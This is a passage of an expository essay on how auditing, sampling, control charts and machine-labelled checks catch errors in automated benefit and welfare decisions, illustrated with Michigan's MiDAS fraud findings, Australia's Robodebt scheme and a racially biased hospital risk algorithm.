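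The last step is to find out why the 40 decisions were wrong. Investigators in the unemployment programme rebuild each claim from verified data, according to the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. They record each error's cause, who was responsible, the point in the process where someone detected it, and what the claimant, employer and agency had done beforehand.

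Suppose the agency's auditors do the same and find that 16 of the 40 errors came from treating four-weekly wages as monthly. Sixteen in a sample of 2,000 is 0.8 per cent, which suggests about 8,000 such errors in the year. An approving officer could have seen this mistake several times over some months without connecting the cases, whereas the auditors see all 16 together.

### Failures too rare to find

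Some failures are so serious that the agency would tolerate very few of them. Suppose it wants to be confident that the system cuts off a dying claimant's benefit in no more than 1 in 10,000 claims. Its auditors check 2,000 claims and find no such case. The formula above is useless here because it gives an interval of zero width when p is zero.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random claims are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the "rule of three", which says that after n clean checks the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 2,000 clean checks, the bound is 0.15 per cent, or 1,500 claims a year. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the agency needs about 30,000 clean checks. At half an hour each, these would take 15,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for nine auditors.

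Even a system that meets the limit will often fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the agency's limit, the chance that 30,000 checks are all clean is about 22 per cent. A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the agency then needs about 47,000 checks in total. Random auditing is usually the wrong method for failures this rare. The agency would do better to have an officer approve every decision that could cause one, if a simple rule can identify those decisions.

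### Small groups

Random samples can similarly miss problems in small groups. A region with 1 per cent of the agency's claims supplies about 20 of the 2,000 in the audit. If the system gets 10 per cent of that region's claims wrong, perhaps because local employers use an unusual payslip, it makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year there instead of 200. The national error rate rises by only 0.08 percentage points, too little to notice when the audit's margin of error is 0.6 points either way.

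The regional figures barely help. The auditors should expect two errors among the 20 claims, but about 12 per cent of the time they will find none. Finding two errors would also be weak evidence of a problem, because a region with the ordinary 2 per cent error rate produces two or more about 6 per cent of the time. If the country had 100 regions of this size, all with the ordinary rate, about six would show two or more errors each year by chance.

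Stratified sampling deals with this by dividing the claims into groups, or strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. In the unemployment programme, according to the US Department of Labor, states sample denied claims from three separate lists, one for monetary refusals, one for refusals related to how the person left the job, and one for all other refusals.

Suppose the agency takes 500 of its 2,000 audits from the small region and 1,500 from everywhere else. It finds 50 errors (10 per cent) in the region and 30 (2 per cent) elsewhere. The regional interval now runs from about 7.4 to 12.6 per cent, which leaves little doubt that something is wrong there.

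The auditors have found 80 errors in 2,000 claims, but the national error rate is not 4 per cent, because the region has a quarter of the audits and only a hundredth of the claims. To correct for this, the agency weights each stratum's rate by its share of all claims:

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.08%

USDA does the same when it combines the states' food-aid error rates into a national rate, weighting each state by its share of benefits. Collecting the extra regional detail makes the national figure slightly less precise. The agency's interval extends about 0.70 points either way, compared with 0.63 for a plain random sample.

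Oversampling small groups can make the overall estimate much less accurate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of AI models' answers to exam questions, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered 80.54 per cent of the questions correctly. With 200 checked answers, the audit's typical error was 4.56 percentage points when the checks were split equally among the confidence groups, and 2.46 when they were split in proportion to group size. The equal split wasted checks on groups with very few answers. So it makes sense to oversample a small group to learn about that group, but to keep the sample roughly proportional when only the total matters.

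The models in this study were mostly overconfident, but this didn't bias the estimate, because the confidence scores served only to sort the answers into groups and the sample was drawn at random within each group. An agency can use its own system's confidence scores in the same way, even if they are unreliable. But it can't audit only the low-confidence claims and treat their error rate as the rate for all claims.

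Stratification also helps the agency measure how many errors its reviewers catch. In an example from Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 100 items are drawn at random from work in which 2 per cent are defective. The sample holds two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with many more defects gives a steadier figure, but the agency must again reweight the results before applying them to ordinary work.

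### How long a change goes unnoticed

A yearly audit finds a fault long after it begins. To catch faults sooner, the agency can audit some claims every week and plot the number of errors on a control chart, which the physicist Walter Shewhart devised in 1924 for factory production. When a week's count reaches a line marked on the chart, somebody investigates.

Suppose the agency audits 200 claims a week and sets the alarm at 10 errors. That adds up to 10,400 claims a year, compared with 2,000 in the yearly audit. Spreading those 2,000 over the year would give about 38 claims a week, with fewer than one error on average, which is too few for a chart to show much.

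At the normal error rate of 2 per cent, the auditors expect four errors a week. The actual number varies by chance and roughly follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. Under this approximation, a normal week has a 0.8 per cent chance of 10 or more errors, so a false alarm occurs about once every 123 weeks.

Suppose a software update doubles the error rate to 4 per cent. The auditors would then find an average of eight errors a week, and the chance of reaching 10 in any week would be about 28 per cent. The average wait for the alarm is 1 divided by 0.28, or about 3.5 weeks. The agency decides about 19,200 claims a week, so the update adds about 385 wrong decisions each week, and about 1,350 before the alarm. In about 7 per cent of cases, the alarm has still not gone off after eight weeks.

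The agency can move the line or audit more claims:

| Audited claims a week | Alarm at | Average wait after the error rate doubles | Extra wrong decisions by then | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 errors | 1.8 weeks | 700 | Once in 20 weeks |
| 200 | 10 errors | 3.5 weeks | 1,350 | Once in 123 weeks |
| 200 | 12 errors | 8.9 weeks | 3,400 | Once in 21 years |
| 400 | 16 errors | 1.9 weeks | 720 | Once in 122 weeks |

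An alarm at eight errors is quick, but staff who investigate two or three false alarms a year may stop taking alarms seriously. Doubling the audit to 400 claims cuts the wait by nearly half without adding false alarms.

A small deterioration can do more damage than a large one because it takes longer to detect. If the error rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent, the chart with its line at 10 takes about 12 weeks on average to signal the change, and by then the system has made about 2,300 extra wrong decisions. Charts that add up the excess over several weeks detect slow drift better than charts that treat each week separately.

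The agency can also track figures that need no auditors, such as the refusal rate, which covers all 19,200 weekly claims. If the system normally refuses 30 per cent of claims, chance alone moves the weekly figure by about a third of a point, so a jump to 32 per cent would stand out at once. However, the agency can't tell from this figure whether the extra refusals are mistakes, since a factory closure might have led many people who do not qualify to claim. Appeals give some evidence of mistakes, but they arrive late, and the people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. Gaube and colleagues give group fairness as an example of something overseers can only judge across many decisions. Comparing refusal rates between groups can point to a fairness problem, but it takes an audit to establish which refusals were wrong.

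An ordinary 95 per cent interval is valid for one look at the data. If auditors recalculate it after every claim and stop as soon as the answer looks decisive, they are more likely to reach a wrong conclusion by chance. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases each and recalculated the interval after every case. The intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5 per cent of the audits.

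A *confidence sequence* avoids this. It is a series of intervals designed to all be right at once, and in the same simulation it succeeded in 99.5 per cent of the audits. For each possible error rate, the auditors start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet, case by case, that the rate is wrong. If the rate is right, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditors discard any rate against which the stake reaches 20, keep the rest as the interval, and can stop whenever they like.

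The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider on average, and the guarantee holds only while the true error rate stays the same. A confidence sequence is therefore useful for checking whether a fixed version of the system meets its limit, while a control chart is better suited to detecting changes.

### Adding machine labels

Human audits are expensive, so the agency might ask a language model to recheck all 1,000,000 decisions and label each one right or wrong. If it simply counts the labels, the model's mistakes go straight into the error rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use the machine's labels without trusting them. Auditors label a small random sample as well, and the gap between human and machine labels on that sample corrects the machine's figure for everything:

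estimated error rate = machine's rate on all claims − (machine's rate on the sample − auditors' rate on the sample)

Suppose the model marks 3 per cent of all decisions as wrong. In the audited sample of 2,000, it marks 62 (3.1 per cent), while the auditors find 40 errors (2 per cent). The model overstates errors by 1.1 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 3.0 − 1.1, or 1.9 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace this old formula to survey sampling. The food-aid audits use a related idea. States review a large sample, USDA reviews part of it again, and a regression combines the two sets of results.

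The precision depends mainly on how much the machine and the auditors disagree. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this kind of method on several scientific problems. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the machine's help and 449 without it. In an analysis of health insurance, the reduction was proportionally much smaller, from 6,653 to 5,569. When they used the machine's labels alone, the interval missed the true value in every application.

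The method is less likely to help when errors are rare. Suppose the agency's model catches 30 of the 40 errors in the sample and wrongly marks 32 correct decisions. It then disagrees with the auditors on 42 claims, more than the number of errors. The corrected interval extends 0.63 percentage points either way, slightly wider than the 0.61 from the auditors alone.

*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the machine's labels an adjustable weight. A weight of 0 ignores the machine, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the machine is biased, so the weight affects only precision. In the agency's case, the best weight is about 0.48:

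| Method, with 2,000 human audits | Interval | Human audits needed for the same precision without a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors alone | ± 0.61 points | 2,000 |
| Model's labels at full weight | ± 0.63 points | about 1,900 |
| Model's labels at the best weight | ± 0.49 points | about 3,100 |
| Better model, which catches 36 of the 40 errors and wrongly marks 4 decisions | ± 0.28 points | about 9,700 |

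*PPI++* found that choosing the weight from the data is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. Small audits are a partial exception. Choi and colleagues cite later studies in which estimating the weight from few human labels added considerable uncertainty.

### When the machine labeller has the same faults

The model that checks the decisions may make the same mistakes as the system that made them. If it also treats four-weekly wages as monthly, it will label the 8,000 decisions with this fault as correct. Even if it catches all the agency's other errors, it will count only 12,000 wrong decisions, or 1.2 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent. Because it labelled a million claims, an ordinary interval around its figure would extend only 0.02 points either way and would not include the true rate.

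The random human audit corrects the estimate. The auditors should find about 40 errors in their 2,000 claims, including about 16 that the model labelled as correct. Accounting for those 16 adds 0.8 percentage points and brings the estimate back to 2 per cent, give or take about 0.39. If the model shared all of the system's faults, it would find no errors, and the result would be the same as from the auditors alone. Shared faults therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for several machine labellers at once, without assuming that they are accurate or that their mistakes are independent.

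Automated judges share mistakes often enough to plan for. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared 84 confident errors by one automated judge with three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against about 121 expected, so asking three models to vote would remove few of these errors. The paper also checked whether human raters had agreed on 72 of the 84 items, and they were unanimous on only 5. Some of the "errors" may therefore have been hard cases on which people disagree, which is another reason to define an error first.

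The protection disappears if the agency stops auditing at random, for example if it measures the model's mistakes once and reuses the correction for years. Ameur and colleagues tested this idea on four AI agents in a partly simulated benchmark, correcting each agent's success rate with a judge's average error rates from an earlier sample. The corrected rates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points and ranked the four agents wrongly in all 250 attempts, because the judge made different mistakes on different kinds of work. With fresh random human audits, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. An agency also needs fresh audits when it moves its system into a new region or changes its software.

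Measuring a judge's mistakes first may not save work. Choi and colleagues calculated whether measuring a judge's error rates and correcting for them would take fewer human labels than having people check a random sample directly. It did in only 6 of 56 pairings of models on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. Judges with high overall accuracy often did badly because they accepted too many wrong answers. At the agency, a model that labels every decision correct would be 98 per cent accurate but would find none of the errors.

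If the auditors saw only the claims that the model flags, they would find more errors per hour but would never see the four-weekly pay cases. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) gives a sound way to use a model to choose the cases most worth a human label. Every claim keeps some chance of selection, and the calculation gives more weight to audited claims that had a low chance. An audited claim that had a 1-in-100 chance of selection counts as 100 claims.

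Gao and colleagues used this approach on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. It reached a given precision with about 870 human labels, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. In their simulations, concentrating audits on cases where the machine judges disagreed did markedly worse than choosing cases uniformly at random. Focusing on disagreements can miss faults that the judges share.

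None of these methods helps if the human auditors also make the same mistake. They have to check the payslips, because if they use the monthly income figure that the software calculated, they will confirm its mistake in all 16 cases and the audit will report an error rate of 1.2 per cent.

### Forty out of 20,000

The yearly audit gives the agency a good estimate of how many decisions are wrong, but it identifies only about 40 of the 20,000 wrong ones. Those 40 claimants can have their decisions corrected. The weekly chart uses five times as many audits, which would identify about 200. Machine labels make the estimate more precise and may point to further suspicious claims, but somebody still has to check those claims.

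To correct the rest, the agency has to identify what caused the errors in the sample. Once the auditors have traced 16 errors to four-weekly pay, the agency can search its records for everyone paid that way, recalculate their income and reopen about 8,000 past decisions. Repairing only the software is cheaper, so an agency may be tempted to stop there. According to the National Employment Law Project's *Workers Denied* (2025), the stated aim of sampling refused unemployment claims is to find system-wide problems so that "future errors can be prevented". Preventing future errors does not help people whom the system has already refused. The next audit would show a lower error rate even if the agency had reopened none of the old cases.

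People don't always want their cases reopened, either. The four-weekly pay mistake led the agency to pay people who did not qualify, so correcting it could mean asking them to return money they have spent. The agency might reasonably decide to reopen all false refusals and let some false approvals stand.

The other 24 errors in the audit had no common cause. They represent about 12,000 isolated errors across the year, which no search of the records will find. A claimant whose rent the scanner misread has a 1-in-500 chance that an auditor will open her file. Otherwise she has to notice the mistake and appeal.

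## Which mistakes does each kind of oversight miss?

A claims officer who opens a file can see that a scanner has misread the rent. She is less likely to notice a fault that affects every file of the same kind, because each file looks plausible on its own. People who monitor samples and statistics can detect such a fault if they measure the right thing, but one misread rent won't show up in their figures.

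### Equal scores, unequal health

American hospitals have used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm turned each patient's insurance claims from the previous year into a risk score. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied its use at one large academic hospital, which had a form of selective review. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who saw further information from the records and considered whether to enrol them.

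The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, and compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure.

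To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year, and hospitals treated this as a prediction of how much care the patient needed. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they had more trouble getting care and received different treatment when they got it. An accurate prediction of their costs therefore understated their needs.

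A doctor could not discover this problem from a single patient's file. She might see a Black patient with five chronic conditions and a fairly high score, and find nothing odd, because the file would not show that White patients with that score tended to be healthier. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and by the researchers' test, the difference could be due to chance. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9 per cent would have been Black.

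A manager with a dashboard could have missed the bias too. The obvious way to check a cost prediction is to compare it with actual costs, and by that measure the predictions were almost equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The researchers found the bias only when they compared scores with how ill patients were.

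The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84 per cent. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tested a statistical measure of how much groups differ in the data. Black and White patients in the high-risk group differed markedly when the target was total cost, but the difference disappeared when the target was chronic illness. A committee could run such a comparison before approving a system.

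### Mistakes that cancel out

Aggregate measures have the opposite weakness, since they can miss individual errors that cancel out. Suppose smudged scans cause the imaginary benefits agency's system to read 5,000 rents as too low and wrongly refuse those claims. Other smudges make it read 5,000 rents as too high and wrongly approve those claims. The system has made 10,000 wrong decisions, but the refusal rate has not changed. If the smudges are spread evenly across the country, the regional figures won't change either. An officer who compares a scan with the number the software read has a fair chance of seeing the mistake.

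A rare but severe error is just as hard to see in the totals. The wrongful refusal of a dying claimant is one of about 5,760 refusals in a week, and a random audit would probably miss it too. An officer who reviews the case with a letter from the claimant's doctor might catch it.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), the system decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud.

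In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a case brought by former claimants, a federal appeals court described how MiDAS made its fraud findings. The system looked for differences between what claimants and employers reported. It spread a person's earnings over a three-month quarter, so someone who had worked only part of the quarter could appear to have hidden income in weeks when she had truthfully reported none. It then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire, and if she did not reply within ten days, it found her guilty of fraud. The court had to accept the claimants' allegations as true at that stage of the case, so this is their account rather than a finding after trial.

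Fraud depends on intent, so somebody would normally have to consider whether a wrong report was a lie or an honest mistake, but no employee did this in the fully automated cases. The system treated a failure to reply as an admission, although people who had found work and stopped claiming had little reason to check their benefits accounts for messages.

The figures available to managers looked encouraging, but they could have come from either a system that had become much better at catching cheats or one that accused innocent people. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), Robert Charette reports that the number of people suspected of fraud rose to about five times its level under the old system. Penalty income raised the agency's funds from around $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year.

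The fault came to light through the people accused. For about a year, FOX 17 reported that innocent claimants faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. In autumn 2015 the agency said its employees would start double-checking the system's findings. In April 2016 the state's Auditor General published a critical report calling on the agency to explain its accusations better. In May 2017 the agency was still working through about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed about 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year, according to its notice *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*.

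According to Charette, the computer alone made 40,195 fraud findings over the whole period, of which 85 per cent were wrong. Another 22,589 findings involved some human work, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. Together, about 44,000 findings were false, although one person may have received more than one. The difference between the two error rates does not measure the value of human review, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Still, requiring staff approval could not have solved the problem by itself, since nearly half the findings that staff had handled were wrong.

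Detecting the problem would have taken very little work. If 85 per cent of the automated findings were wrong, a random audit of ten files would have found at least six false accusations 99 times out of 100.

### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale with the programme commonly called Robodebt, which sought to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It ran from early 2015 to late 2019, according to Services Australia, the government's benefits agency. Most of what is known about it comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to demand evidence.

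The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the Department of Human Services obtained a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported their income and invited them to prove otherwise. If they did not, it demanded the money back.

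Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports no income while she is out of work. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation produces A$1,000 of undeclared income for each fortnight she was out of work. But the law based her benefit on what she actually earned in each fortnight. If her employer gave the tax office the exact dates she worked, the department could average over that shorter period, but employers often gave the whole year as the period worked.

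For years before Robodebt, the department had treated differences between tax and benefit records as a reason to investigate. According to the Royal Commission's overview, quoted in the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if that did not explain the difference, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Robodebt removed these steps in most cases and left the person to disprove the debt online, sometimes for work done five years earlier. The department deliberately left its compliance staff's telephone number off the letters. It planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year.

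Managers had figures that pointed to the fault. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department would have to use averages for most of the others. The Royal Commission concluded that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a collection of passages from the inquiry's report by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia. By 27 January 2017, the department's records showed that it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

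But senior managers judged the programme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, so a false debt counted as a success just as a true one did. Faster automation would improve both figures even if it made the debts less accurate.

System approval also failed. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way income was assessed would not change, so the ministers could not question the rule.

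The public learned of the problem in December 2016 and January 2017, when newspapers and social media carried many stories of wrong debts. Some people had first heard of their debt from a debt collector. A staff member told a journalist that colleagues had warned of errors, and a summary of the complaint said officers could not check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. The department paused the online system in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the system, but a senior official misled the investigation. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law, and the department resumed using it. The department stopped relying on averages alone only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019, more than four years after the first pilots, that aspects of the process were unlawful.

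*Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee report, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. According to the Royal Commission, it later repaid A$746 million.

This systematic error was visible in individual files, unlike the bias in the hospital algorithm. An officer who obtained fortnightly payslips would have seen at once that the average was wrong. Evidence that the system did not use helps reviewers, as it did the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County.

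In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, an influential argument against relying on individual reviewers, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect. He proposes that agencies publish their reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that any human review works, and obtain approval after public scrutiny. Robodebt supports the proposal, because an honest public description would have had to mention averaging. The case also supports keeping investigators who can contact claimants and employers, since the department lost an effective check when it removed them.

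### Fire alarms and police patrols

Both failures became public because people complained. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) makes a useful distinction between two ways the US Congress supervises government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations itself by examining a sample of what agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups challenge agency decisions, and it responds when they complain.

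McCubbins and Schwartz argue that politicians sensibly prefer fire alarms. Patrols spend much of their time on decisions that harmed nobody, and a small sample misses many violations. With fire alarms, the people affected do much of the searching. A benefits agency has similar reasons to value appeals. The claimant whose rent the scanner misread knows her rent, so she is much more likely to notice the mistake than an auditor who opens one file in 500.

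But most people do not appeal. KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, reports in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that insurers selling plans through the federal marketplace refused 19 per cent of claims for care within their networks. Patients appealed against fewer than 1 per cent of these refusals, and about 44 per cent of those appeals succeeded. In Medicare Advantage, the private insurance option for older Americans, KFF found that patients and doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of insurers' 2023 refusals to approve care in advance. Insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the refusals challenged.

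It would be wrong to infer from the low appeal rates that nearly all the other refusals were right. It would also be wrong to apply the success rate to all refusals, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor willing to help. To estimate the total number of false refusals from appeals, an agency needs two figures it usually lacks:

false refusals = successful appeals ÷ (share of wrongly refused people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

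Suppose 1,000 appeals succeed in a year, all of them justified, and appeal officers accept 90 per cent of justified appeals. If half of all wrongly refused people appeal, the system made about 2,200 false refusals. If only one in fifty appeals, it made about 55,600. The agency would see the same 1,000 successful appeals in either case. It can find out which estimate is closer by auditing a random sample of refusals, including those nobody challenged.

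People may not appeal for many reasons, such as the sum being too small to justify the effort, the letter going to an old address, or an assumption that the computer is right. Robodebt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, so people could not easily tell what to dispute. The Black patients in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues had even less information. To object, they would have had to know that the hospital had a score for them and that White patients with the same score were healthier.

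People also have no reason to appeal against a mistake in their favour, so finding one usually takes a patrol, such as an audit. Michigan Capitol Confidential describes a later Michigan state audit of unemployment fraud, which found that the agency had set penalties too low about half the time. In 84 per cent of a sample of 25 cases, the agency had set the wrong penalty or none at all. The auditors blamed the way it had programmed MiDAS.

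A successful appeal can correct one decision without changing the method that produced it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that an Australian administrative tribunal ruled against income averaging in numerous individual cases. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the programme continued. The Royal Commission recommended that the departments set up systems to identify tribunal cases with wider legal importance and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings. It also recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, which would add regular checks to a system that relies on people to appeal.

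The imaginary agency could record the cause of every successful appeal, as auditors do for the errors they find. Five successful appeals about the same kind of payslip would be a good reason to search the records for similar cases. The agency would learn much less from a fall in the number of appeals, since decisions might have improved or the appeal form might have become harder to find.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

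Some wrong refusals leave no evidence even for an auditor. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and grants 7,000 loans, of which 95 per cent are repaid. The lender can count the 350 loans that were not repaid, but it can't tell how many of the 3,000 people it refused would have repaid, because it never lent to them. The repayment rate would be the same whether 300 or 2,700 of them would have repaid.

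Wrongful refusals are easier to find in benefit claims, because entitlement depends on facts such as income and rent, which an auditor can still check after a refusal. Decisions about loans, job applications and bail depend on predictions, and a refusal prevents anyone from testing the prediction behind it.

The lender could test its refusals by approving a random sample of them. If it lends to 300 of the 3,000 and 240 repay, it can estimate that about 80 per cent of the whole group would have repaid, which is 2,400 people, give or take about 140. The 60 unpaid loans may be a reasonable cost for a bank. A court would find it much harder to justify randomly releasing people it thought were dangerous.

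*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses differences in leniency between human decision-makers to evaluate an algorithm. Some loan officers lend more readily than others, and if cases are assigned at random, their applicants are comparable. The method starts with the most lenient officers' loans, because the outcomes of those loans are known. The algorithm refuses enough of them to match a stricter officer's refusal rate, and the method then compares defaults among the remaining loans with defaults among the stricter officer's loans. This allows a fair comparison without new experiments, but it gives no information about applicants whom even the lenient officers refused.

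Missing outcomes can also make a system's mistakes look correct. If the system wrongly rates people in one district as poor risks and the lender stops lending there, there will be no new repayments to show that the rating was wrong. When the lender retrains the system on its own loans, the data will include no recent loans from that district.

### When the measure becomes a target

A measure that works at first can stop working once people have a reason to improve it. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Suppose the benefits agency rewards managers for reducing the share of appeals that succeed. Managers could do this by making better decisions, but they could also tell appeal officers to be stricter, which would leave more mistakes in place. A news site that judges its article generator by the number of corrections could lower that number by making it harder for readers to report errors.

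The Robodebt savings figure was misleading even without manipulation, because it counted false debts as savings from the start. The hospital algorithm's cost target was also wrong from the start, but less obviously, since sicker patients do usually cost more. A random audit by people with no stake in the result guards against all of these faults, provided the auditors check whether a debt was real or how ill a patient was, and not only whether the software followed its rules.

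### Errors and degrees of oversight compared

Selective review depends on its selection rule, which may share the system's faults. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably detect the limits of their own abilities, and that even a system that detects uncertainty may have no way to pass the case to a person. The agency's software miscalculates income from four-weekly pay without registering any uncertainty, so a rule that refers only low-confidence claims will send none of these cases to an officer.

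Charts that compare this week with earlier weeks can detect drift, where a system gets worse over time, but they can miss a system that was wrong from its first day because there is no good earlier period to compare it with. Michigan did have figures from before MiDAS, and the fivefold rise in suspected fraud should have prompted a check.

The table describes oversight in which reviewers have the time and authority to change decisions, and auditors sample at random and use independent evidence. Where these conditions do not hold, as in nominal approval, each degree of oversight misses more mistakes.

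| Type of error | Per-case approval | Selective review | Sampling audit | Aggregate oversight | System approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Can correct it if the evidence is in the file | Misses it unless the rule picks out the case | Estimates how common it is, but corrects only sampled cases | Usually misses it | Misses the individual case, but can require better scanning or data entry |
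| Systematic | Often misses it, unless reviewers have independent evidence and report patterns | Misses it if the selection rule shares the fault | Finds it if it is common enough | Finds it if it changes a relevant measure | Can prevent it if the committee sees and tests the real rule |
| Rare but severe | Can catch it, though attention lapses when errors are rare | Works well if a simple rule identifies the dangerous cases | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | Can bar the system from deciding such cases, if somebody foresees them |
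| Subgroup | Usually misses it, because it takes a comparison between groups | Usually misses it, unless the rule selects cases from the group | Finds it if the sample includes enough of the group | Finds it if the figures are split by group and measure the right outcome | Can find it by testing each group before launch |
| Drift | Often misses gradual change | May miss it as the selection rule becomes outdated | Finds it if audits are frequent | Finds sudden changes quickly and gradual ones slowly | Misses it until the next review |

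## Does human approval make decisions more consistent?

An agency might keep its approving officers even if they catch few mistakes, because it hopes they make its decisions more consistent. "Consistent" can mean that the same case gets the same answer if it is decided twice, that similar cases get similar answers, or that the answers are right.

A system can decide the same case the same way each time and treat like cases alike, yet still get them wrong. Suppose the law sets the income limit for a benefit at 12,500 a year, but an agency's software still uses last year's limit of 12,000. The software would wrongly refuse every claimant who earns 12,300, each time they applied.

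The four-weekly pay fault also makes decisions inconsistent in the second sense. The software gives each claimant the same answer every time, but it treats someone paid 1,000 every four weeks as poorer than someone who earns the same yearly total but is paid monthly.

If every claim has one right answer and the agency always finds it, the other two kinds of consistency follow. But some decisions, such as the length of a prison sentence, have a range of defensible answers. Consistency then matters for its own sake, because two people who did the same thing should not serve very different terms just because they had different judges.

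### How much people differ

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements, such as when two doctors reach different decisions about identical patients, or one doctor decides differently in the morning and in the afternoon.

Their best-known example comes from an insurance company whose underwriters, the staff who set premiums, priced the same cases independently. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes the measure as the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two. If one quotes $9,500 and the other $16,700, the difference is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, which gives 55 per cent.

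That was also the median difference the audit found, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43 per cent. When the researchers asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10 per cent. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* points out that high and low quotes may be two mistakes that don't balance out, since the low quote may bring in unprofitable business and the high one may send a good customer to a competitor.

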